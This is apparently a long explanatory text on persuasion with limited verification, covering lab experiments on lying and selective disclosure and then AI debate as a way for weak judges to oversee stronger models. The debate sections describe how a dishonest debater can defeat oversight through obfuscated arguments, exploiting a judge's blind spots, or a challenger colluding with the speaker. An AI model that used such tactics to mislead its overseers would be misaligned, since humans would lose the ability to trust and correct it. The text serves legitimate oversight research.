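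When a hand needed 11 to count as good, speakers with bad hands told the truth about 20 percent of the time in the two versions with a card. Most of those who told the truth had little to gain by lying. When the speaker chose the card, only 7 percent of those with a bad hand and a card of at least 7 told the truth, compared with 25 percent of those with two lower cards, whose lies would usually have failed. The assumption that speakers look for a lie that will succeed is therefore fairly accurate when a lie is likely to succeed.

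Speakers showed their higher card 96 percent of the time. Listeners who could choose which card to check were less systematic: they checked the higher of the two claims 65 percent of the time, and none did so in every round. Listeners who were shown a card mainly considered whether it was high enough, while those who chose the card mainly considered whether it matched the claim. Listeners who chose caught a false claim in 30 percent of the cases where the speaker claimed a good hand, and then nearly always rejected.

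The next table shows how these habits affected different hands when the total needed was 11.

| Hand | Rounds | Accepted in best equilibrium | Accepted, speaker chose card | Accepted, listener chose card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, no card of 7 or more | 591 | 0% | 14% | 23% |
| Good, no card of 7 or more | 51 | 0% | 43% | 69% |
| Bad, with a card of 7 or more | 218 | 100% | 68% | 44% |
| Good, with a card of 7 or more | 580 | 100% | 87% | 88% |

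When listeners chose which card to check, they caught more of the speakers who had one high card and lied about the other. But they also accepted more speakers with two weak cards, because they tended to accept any claim that passed the check. These differences almost cancelled out: there were about 314 wrong decisions in 1,440 rounds when the listener chose and 335 when the speaker did. The similar totals therefore do not mean that the players reached the same equilibrium.

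### Would a fixed rule have done better?

Burdea and colleagues also calculated how various rules would have performed against the speakers' actual behaviour. When a total of 11 was needed, the best simple rule was to check the higher claim and accept if the speaker claimed a good hand, the check confirmed the claim and the checked card was at least 7. This rule would have been right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for the best response to the speakers' behaviour. The simple rule is also optimal with commitment, when every speaker makes her best reply. It would have done better than the predicted 81 percent because some speakers confessed to bad hands or lied about their higher card.

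The fair random check would have been right 79.2 percent of the time. If every speaker had replied optimally, it would have been right only about 73 percent of the time, because every bad hand except two ones could have passed half the time. The experiment therefore gives listeners no reason to prefer a lottery in this problem, and neither does theory. The experiment cannot show whether people would use a lottery well when they need one, such as when a judge wants two testimonies to differ.

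These calculations assume that speakers would not have changed their claims in response to the rule, which is a problem for rules that exploit a habit. Speakers with bad hands often claimed a total of exactly 11, so a listener who checked at random but rejected any claimed total below 12 would have been right 82 percent of the time. Once speakers knew the rule, they could claim 12 instead. Testing the value of commitment would require a listener who announces his rule before the speaker makes her claim.

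### Whether listeners discount cherry-picked evidence

Like the score of 0.6 in the earlier example, a card of 6 should persuade the listener if he picked it at random, but not if the speaker showed it as her higher card. The hand reaches 11 with probability 5/9 in the first case and only 3/11 in the second. When speakers in the experiment claimed a good hand that included a 6 and showed the 6, listeners usually rejected the claim, but they still accepted it too often, more than 40 percent of the time.

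In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) varied how much evidence the speaker could choose from. In their experiment, 414 students in New York played 30 rounds, always as speaker or always as listener. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The speaker knew its color and saw some balls drawn from it with replacement. In three of the six treatments, she could show the listener at most one ball, from 1, 10 or 50 draws. The listener knew the number of draws and stated how likely he thought it was that the urn was red. He earned more on average for an accurate answer, while the speaker earned more the higher his answer was.

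| Letter on the ball | Share in red urn | Share in yellow urn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 45% |

The same letter can mean very different things depending on how many balls the speaker drew. If she has only one ball and shows a B, the urn is red with probability 0.25/0.45, or about 56 percent. If she has ten and always shows the best one, a B means that she had no A. That would be very unusual with a red urn, so the probability falls below 1 percent. An A also becomes less persuasive as the number of balls grows. After an A, the probability of a red urn is 82 percent if she had one ball, 60 percent if she had ten and barely 50 percent if she had fifty.

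Most speakers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When they had one ball, they showed it only 66 percent of the time, but when they had 10 or 50, they almost always showed one, usually a good one. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, avoided showing high letters when the urn was yellow. Because of them, listeners could learn more from the evidence than if every speaker had chosen the most favourable ball.

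Listeners became more sceptical as the number of balls increased, so they understood that the speaker was selecting which ball to show. But they still overestimated the chance of a red urn. Their mistakes were about as large when the speaker had selected the evidence as when she had concealed some of it, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. Requiring speakers to show a ball would not help much, since those with many balls already do so.

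This experiment tests the listener's scepticism more directly than the card game does, because he reports a belief. But his reported beliefs do not show how many wrong yes-or-no decisions he would make. If he believes 75 percent when he should believe 60, he accepts either way. The listeners also had unusually good conditions for learning, because they knew how many balls the speaker had and saw all of them after each round, whereas an employer rarely finds out what an applicant left out.

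People also infer too little from what a speaker leaves out when she is free to show everything. Montero and Sheth (2019) found that naivety about hidden information was robust in their experiment. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, speakers revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. These speakers expected listeners to be suspicious of someone who disclosed only one of the two, but the listeners did not become more sceptical. In both experiments, speakers could have avoided withholding information, so the results cannot show how a listener treats a speaker who has to leave something out because she can prove only one fact.

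### Speakers who cannot find a winning lie

So far the listener has relied on evidence to stop undeserving speakers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, ask what he can do if he cannot check anything. He announces a codex, which is a list of if-then conditions that the speaker's answers must satisfy. A fully rational speaker would always find answers that pass. The model instead assumes that she follows a simple procedure:

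1. If her true answers satisfy every condition, she gives them.
2. Otherwise, she finds a condition that they violate, changes the answer it concerns so as to satisfy it, and sees whether the new set of answers passes.
3. If it does not, she goes back to her true answers and tries another violated condition. If none of them leads to success, she tells the truth and fails.

For example, suppose the listener asks three yes-or-no questions and wants to accept only people whose three answers are the same. If he demands that the second and third answers match the first, anyone can see how to change her answers, and everyone passes. (The formal model lets her change several answers at once if each change follows from a separate condition.)

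Suppose the listener arranges the questions in a circle and requires that, whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the later of the two. Someone whose true answers are yes, no, no violates this condition, because her third and first answers differ and her second does not match her first. If she changes her second answer to yes, she has yes, yes, no, which violates another condition. The six undeserving sets of answers form a loop in which each correction leads to the next, so no undeserving speaker finds the accepted answers under this codex, even though they are the same as under the first.

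Two states are neighbours if they differ in one answer. The listener can accept every deserving speaker who tells the truth and reject everyone else if and only if each connected group of reject states contains such a loop. The job example has only three reject states, and they do not form a loop. But the employer could make one by adding an irrelevant question, such as whether the worker was born on an odd day. The weakness is that a worker who thinks about what the employer wants will claim two good records, regardless of the conditions.

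In other problems, the listener can succeed only if some deserving speakers lie. For instance, he can demand one more favourable fact than he needs and word the codex so that speakers exaggerate by one. Speakers with just enough favourable facts then pass, and those with one fewer still fail.

### Testing the procedure

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the procedure online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a game theory course. They first asked the participants whether they went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then asked them to imagine that they could enter a lottery only if their answers to the same questions satisfied six conditions, and that nobody could verify the answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied all six. Each participant faced one of three sets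 of conditions, called codexes.

| Codex | Passed: true answers satisfy it | Passed: procedure leads to a winning lie | Passed: procedure leads to no winning lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 54% | 36% |
| Second | 88% | 63% | 45% |
| Third | 81% | nobody in this group | 34% |

The differences are in the direction that the model predicts. Under the first codex, 68 percent of the successful participants in the middle group gave the answers that the procedure leads to. The last group found the task harder. Many of its members succeeded, but they took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 seconds for those whose true answers passed.

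Some participants may have failed because they did not want to lie. In the last group under the third codex, 44 percent repeated their true answers. About three in five of those who changed their answers passed. The experiment cannot distinguish people who refused to lie from people who tried and gave up, because the procedure ends with the truth in both cases.

The third codex was supposed to separate deserving from undeserving speakers perfectly, but in practice it would have rejected 19 percent of the deserving and accepted 34 percent of the undeserving. If all eight sets of answers were equally likely, it would err about 30 percent of the time, while a listener who rejected everyone would err 25 percent of the time. At these pass rates, using the codex is better than ignoring the answers only if between about 30 and 78 percent of speakers are deserving.

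### What this changes about the design

With a fully rational speaker, the listener loses nothing by explaining his rule, and a clear rule prevents deserving speakers from failing by mistake. In the 2012 model, the listener has a reason to make the rule harder to understand, because clear conditions for unverified answers also let an undeserving speaker know what to say. But if an employer says that only the first firm's reference counts, a worker with a bad record there still cannot produce a good one. The listener can therefore be clear about the evidence he wants and save any complexity for questions whose answers he cannot check.

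The listener could also hide what he is looking for. In *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014), a listener wants to find scholars interested in at least two fields among law, economics and history. If he asks about each field directly, a dishonest applicant may notice that anyone who says no to one field must say yes to the other two to pass. He can instead ask about three books, each familiar only to people interested in a particular pair of fields. Successful applicants then say yes to one book or to all three, so no single answer determines another. A dishonest applicant who notices only links between two answers has to guess, and she passes half the time. One who can work out the third answer from the other two always passes. In the model, honest applicants answer truthfully without trying to guess the rule.

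A rule that works because it is hard to game may stop working if the speaker has more time, hires an adviser or talks to someone who has already passed. In the job example, if every worker learned the winning answers to an unverified questionnaire, the employer would do no better than if it took workers at their word. A rule that requires a good reference from the first firm does not have this weakness.

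## How AI debate narrows a dispute to one step

So far the listener has faced one informed party, who always wants a yes. AI debate adds a second, who wants a no. It is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

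1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each debater trains to win as often as possible, and a win for one is a loss for the other. Once the debaters are trained, a user can take a debater's answer without running the debate.

Suppose two AI debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which the judge prefers. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of comparing everything about the two places. The first debater can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The proposal depends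 on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question.

### Following a false count to one number

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, the proponent, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. The judge can add, and can test one number, but has no time to test all 16. The proponent must therefore divide its count between the two halves of the range, and the other debater, the challenger, chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until only one number is left.

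| Range in dispute | Proponent's count | True count | How the proponent divides its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The challenger disputes that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and the proponent loses.

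The counts for the two parts must add up to the count for the whole, so if the whole count is wrong, at least one part's count is wrong too, and the challenger can pursue that part. If the original count is right, the proponent can give true counts throughout, and the challenger cannot win.

Narrowing a range of 16 numbers to one takes four halvings, and narrowing a range of a billion takes about thirty. But the judge needs the challenger's help to choose between the halves. A judge who tossed a coin each time would reach the false claim about 15 in only one of 16 debates on average. With a billion numbers and one false claim, the chance would be one in a billion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a more general bound. If a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

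The same approach could settle a dispute over a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages. One debater claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debater thereby accepts everything before that lemma, and so cannot object to one step after another. The debate then continues until the judge has to check only a single inference. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people might be bad at checking an inference that contains words they do not understand.

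### What the PSPACE theorem claims

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the running time grows exponentially. Examples include counting the primes below 2ⁿ and finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. If such a judge instead checks a solution from a single AI system, it can handle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

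The proof relies on a standard description of PSPACE problems as games in which two players, a proponent and a challenger, take turns making statements to a judge. The answer to a problem is yes if the proponent, who moves first, can get the judge to accept no matter how the challenger replies.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm rather than a person. It therefore does not establish that training would produce such play, or that people could judge it correctly. Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. But they took the theorem as a sign that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle.

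### Reading random bits of a debate

Complexity theorists had already studied debates in which the judge reads very little. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, considered two powerful players, one arguing for yes and the other for no, who take turns writing on a tape. The judge, called the verifier, tosses coins to decide which few bits of the tape to read. According to *Random Debators and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (1993), a constant number of bits and on the order of log n coin tosses are enough if and only if the problem is in PSPACE. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, showed that if a circuit of size s defines an ordinary debate, the checkable version can be kept to a length of about s, up to logarithmic factors.

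Reading random bits helps only if a false claim affects many of them. In the prime example, a false claim affects a single line at the bottom of the tree, so the players have to write in a code that spreads any error across many bits. The PCP theorem, a related result about written proofs, uses a code that lets a verifier test a solution by reading three random bits.

This approach needs a precisely defined computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as a black box that a computation can consult, and notes that the PCP theorem is false for such computations. In its protocols, the challenger identifies the step to check.

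### Flaws that neither side can locate

The challenger won the dispute over primes because it knew which half of each range contained the error. Drawing on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a challenger may be unable to locate the error. In the obfuscated arguments problem they described, a long argument contains a few false steps, and both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which steps are false.

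A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the challenger could always tell which one, it could factor the number by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges.

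Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, but they found that a debater could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying. To defend a wrong answer, the debater picks a related sub-claim with about an even chance of being true, argues that it is true, and uses it to support the answer. After the debater does this many times, the argument is likely to rest on several false sub-claims, and the debater does not need to know which ones are false.

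Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The judge would find any step of an honest argument correct, but also almost any step of a dishonest one. If one of 10,000 steps is false, the judge has to check 5,000 at random to have an even chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might support only arguments small enough for a random search to find any flaw and arguments robust enough that the conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems whose solutions a fast randomized algorithm can check. The hope that debate could settle every problem in PSPACE had depended on debaters with unlimited computing power.

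### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscated arguments by making the proponent write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Their simplest protocol has three stages:

1. The proponent writes out every step of the computation, ending with its answer.
2. The challenger names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. The proponent wins if the step is correct.

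If the answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the entries before it. The challenger can find such a step by carrying out the computation itself. For a computation with T steps, each debater needs time of order T log T, while the judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times, however large T is. The side with the right answer has a winning strategy, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the protocol doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

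This version allows cross-examination, so the participants can question separate copies of a debater that do not communicate. The judge also does not have to read the whole transcript. Without cross-examination, the proponent can state the full contents of the computer's memory halfway through a computation of T steps, and the challenger says which half contains the error. They repeat this until one step remains. The judge then has to read about log T of these memory states, so debate without cross-examination saves time only if the computation uses little memory.

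People may disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as random, with a fixed probability of a yes for each question. Irving and colleagues had left this case open. A debater that controlled the random outcomes could choose a series of individually plausible results that led to a very unlikely conclusion. The 2023 protocol prevents this as follows:

1. At each step, the proponent states the probability that the next entry is a yes.
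2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and write a yes if the result is no higher than the stated probability. If either number is truly random, the other debater cannot control the result.
3. The challenger may stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability.
4. The judge then collects human answers to that one question and compares their frequency with the stated probability. If the challenger never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final entry.

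Suppose the proponent is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves one out and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the challenger disputes the probability, human raters examine the study, and the proponent wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The theorem guarantees that the side with the right answer can win at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The computation must be fairly insensitive to errors in human judgment: if the probability that the human answers yes changes by at most ε on every question, the probability that the computation outputs yes must change by at most Kε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers. For an arbitrary computation, K may be as large as T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below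 √T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question.

The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, and the full argument must be short enough to write out. The proponent can supply its own solution but must then show it to the challenger and the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that the proponent cannot keep such a solution hidden from them in a debate where an honest challenger needs only limited computing power. The judge could do that challenger's work alone, so the debate offers no more privacy than an exchange with a single debater.

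### Making the proponent find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that the debaters explore only in part. It calls the proponent the prover and its opponent the estimator. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities, not find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
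2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The prover gains points if these imply a different probability for the original question and it predicted the direction of the difference. It loses points if it predicted the wrong direction.
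5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process for higher stakes. In the last round, a person judges one small piece of the argument, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover then has to choose one for which this estimate is badly wrong. Whichever it chooses is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. In the older protocol, the challenger would have lost because it could not find the flaw.

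An honest prover also needs its argument to be stable. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If 17 chosen at random are wrong, the majority always reverses, but each of the 66 is wrong with probability only 17/66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one error reverses the majority, and ρ is 50.

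The main theorem shows that if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for every prover, even without stability, some estimator limits the prover's average score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly.

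The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This term is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when each claim divides into a few parts. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier version by defining stability through the separate probability of error in each sub-claim instead of conditional probabilities.

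The protocol rejects some correct arguments. One wrong step can make a mathematical proof fail, so a proof with q steps has ρ = q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

They also show that, if both assumptions hold for nearly every question, a prover trained to an equilibrium will answer nearly every question correctly. In this equilibrium, the estimator responds to the prover's strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four claims needed to argue that an AI system is safe. A result like this would support the claim that good performance in debate implies honesty. The other three are that the system has become good at debate, that it will stay about as honest in use, and that its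 users can tolerate some errors.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same stable problems:

1. The proponent divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. The challenger either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case the proponent loses, or picks one sub-claim at random.
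3. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a fixed depth d, and the judge checks the one that remains.

The challenger does not need to know where the flaw is. Suppose the proponent claims that 66 of the 99 studies support its conclusion, but most of the 99 do not. Then at least 17 of those 66 sub-claims are false, and a challenger who picks one at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the proponent relies on only 50 studies, the challenger can reject the argument as too fragile. In general, the challenger can solve a linear programme to decide how to choose, and will then find a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round.

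The chance of reaching a flaw at the bottom is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds (d = 3), this is 1/64, so about 300 debates would expose a false claim with 99 percent probability. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive search would have to check nearly a million of them. An honest proponent with a correct and sufficiently stable argument wins every time, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim.

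The guarantee holds for each question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions. Each side's honest strategy also works against any opponent, so the challenger, unlike the estimator, does not have to adapt to a particular proponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. When the most stable way to divide a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ judgments, whether people make them or the debaters predict them. For long arguments that depend on every step, this is no better than searching the whole tree, so the limit that Barnes and Christiano described still applies.

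Further progress would have to use structure in the judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. Li and colleagues describe protocols of this kind that succeed if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of their own stability requirement, and it is hard to see why human judgments would satisfy the second.

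## Setting a rule for a judge who checks one step

The judge of a debate and the employer who can call only one firm must both decide a large question after checking a small part of it. The table compares their positions.

| | One-fact persuasion | One-step debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the facts | one speaker, who wants a yes | a proponent arguing for yes and a challenger arguing for no |
| Who picks the item | the speaker, or the listener after hearing a claim | the challenger, in the simplest protocols |
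| What the item shows | usually something that only bears on the request | a false step defeats the argument, but a true one leaves the other steps open |
| What the judge knows beforehand | how likely each state is and what the speaker can prove in it | how to check a single step |
| Whether he can commit | yes, though he often does not need to | yes, if the designers fix the judge and the protocol before training |

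Published work covers some of these comparisons. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 model of two debaters is the two-speaker counterpart of their later models, and Irving and colleagues compared what a judge can decide with one AI system and with two. Sher compared evidence the speaker chooses with evidence the listener requests. The other comparisons are inferences from the two sets of models, and no published theorem extends the persuasion results to AI debate.

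A false step can settle a dispute because Irving and colleagues' rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Letting one flaw decide the debate suits a chain of reasoning better than a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, where one bad piece may not matter. For cases built from weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

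The debate theorems that assume perfect play don't require probabilities, because the side with the right answer always wins. But if a challenger can miss a flaw, the judge needs probabilities as much as the listener in a persuasion problem does.

Randomizing also matters less when there are two capable debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* considers questions whose answer depends on every bit of an input. For an input of a million bits, a judge who doesn't randomize must read at least 20 bits, and one who does must read at least 17 to be right two-thirds of the time. In the simplest protocol, the judge does most of this reading just to learn which step the challenger has named, then reads three more bits to check it.

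### An argument with 20 steps

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI system presents a judge with a 20-step argument. With probability 1/2 all the steps are true, and the judge should accept the argument. Otherwise exactly one step is false, equally likely to be any of the 20, and he should reject it. He can check one step, and for now his checks are accurate.

If the judge accepts whenever the speaker proves a step, he always accepts, because even a flawed argument has 19 true steps. His error probability is 0.5. If he always checks step 7, he catches one flaw in 20, so he errs with probability 0.5 × 19/20, or 0.475. Checking a step at random gives the same error probability.

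The two rules have different error probabilities if the speaker can choose where to put the flaw. The speaker will then keep step 7 true, which returns the fixed check's error probability to 0.5. The random check's error probability stays at 0.475 if the speaker doesn't know which step the judge will draw.

No rule for one speaker and one check does better, for the same reason as in the earlier example with an even number of ones. If the judge accepts a sound argument with probability a, the probabilities of wrongly accepting an argument with each of the 20 possible flaws add up to at least 19a. Each flaw has probability 1/40, so the error probability is at least 0.5(1 − a) + 19a/40 = 0.5 − 0.025a, which is never below 0.475.

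Now a challenger names one step for the judge to check. If the argument has a flaw, the challenger finds it with probability 0.9. The judge accepts the argument if the named step is true. He errs only if the challenger misses a flaw, so the error probability falls to 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. He would have to check 18 of the 20 steps at random to do as well.

Suppose the judge also misjudges a step one time in ten, and the challenger always names a step, even if the argument is sound.

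| Argument | Step the challenger names | Probability | Chance of a wrong decision | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | a true step | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| Flawed | the false step | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Flawed | a true step | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The error probability is now 0.14. In general, if the challenger finds the flaw with probability q and the judge misjudges a step with probability e, the error probability is

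½ − ½ q(1 − 2e).

A random draw is equivalent to a challenger with q = 1/20. With q = 0.5 and the same judge, the error probability would be 0.3. A judge who can only guess whether a step is true has e = 1/2, and even a perfect challenger would not help such a judge.

### Who should name the step

In this example, the judge should let the challenger name the step to check if the challenger finds the flaw more than one time in 20. But the formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, and a challenger has an incentive to look for steps that the judge gets wrong.

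Suppose two of the 20 steps look false to the judge even when they are true, and he judges all the others correctly. He still misjudges one true step in ten. A challenger that knows these two steps can defeat every sound argument by naming one of them. The judge then rejects every argument, and his error probability is 0.5 instead of 0.14. His accuracy on randomly chosen steps therefore poorly predicts his accuracy on steps an opponent selects.

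The judge would do better if the challenger stayed silent when it found no flaw. With random mistakes, he would then never reject a sound argument, and the error probability would fall from 0.14 to 0.095. But a challenger that loses nothing by a false accusation has no reason to stay silent. The designers of an AI system can try to change this by penalizing failed challenges, which the listener in the persuasion models cannot do.

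When the challenger names no step, the judge can easily fall back on checking one at random. If his checks are accurate, this lowers the error probability only from 0.05 to 0.0475. But if the challenger has stopped working, or has learned to cooperate with the speaker, the random check still keeps the error probability at 0.475. The judge should not replace a working challenger with a random draw, because doing so in one debate out of ten would raise the error probability from 0.05 to 0.0925.

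Random checks are much more useful when a flawed argument contains many false steps. If ten of the 20 steps are false, one random check reduces the error probability to 0.25, and five reduce it to about 0.008. The judge therefore needs the challenger most when the argument depends on one well-hidden mistake.

### What an unrefuted claim is worth

Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each can reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player claims that a pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal that pixel and win. Irving and colleagues therefore treat a player who doesn't reveal the pixel as admitting that the claim is true.

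This inference is safe because both players can see the photograph. But in the 20-step example, the challenger may have missed the flaw, so how much weight the judge should give an unrefuted argument depends on the challenger's skill and on how common sound arguments are. The next table gives the probability that an argument is sound after the judge checks one step and correctly finds it true.

| Share of arguments that are sound | Random step | Challenger finds half of flaws | Challenger finds 90% of flaws |
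|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 52.6% |

If only one argument in ten is sound, the judge should reject an argument even when a challenger who finds half of all flaws has failed to refute it. If the challenger finds 90 percent of flaws, accepting an unrefuted argument is barely the right choice. With this challenger, a judge who has promised to accept every unrefuted argument would want to break his promise if sound arguments became slightly rarer.

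The judge could also decline to decide. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every difficult question by saying that nobody knows the answer.

### A few pixels and verified quotations

In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge saw evidence that nobody could forge. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from four or six of their inked pixels. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

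| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest side wins if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The pixels the debaters chose helped the judge more than random ones, even though one debater was trying to mislead. But with four pixels, most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit. Random checks in the persuasion models also require the speaker to commit to a claim.

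The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, just as a worker cannot prove that she lacks a licence. The debaters chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether AI systems can learn to debate or whether people can judge them.

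Later experiments replaced pixels with text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, and the judge could rely on quotations verified against it. As with a genuine reference, a debater cannot invent a verified quotation but can choose which one to show. The second debater can answer with a quotation that the first left out.

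The hidden passage may account for much of debate's benefit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review these experiments and report that debate had a smaller advantage when judges could read the passage themselves. They conclude that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. They also describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. In those areas, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

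### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues then ran their own tests with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike in many earlier experiments, no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

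The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
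| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
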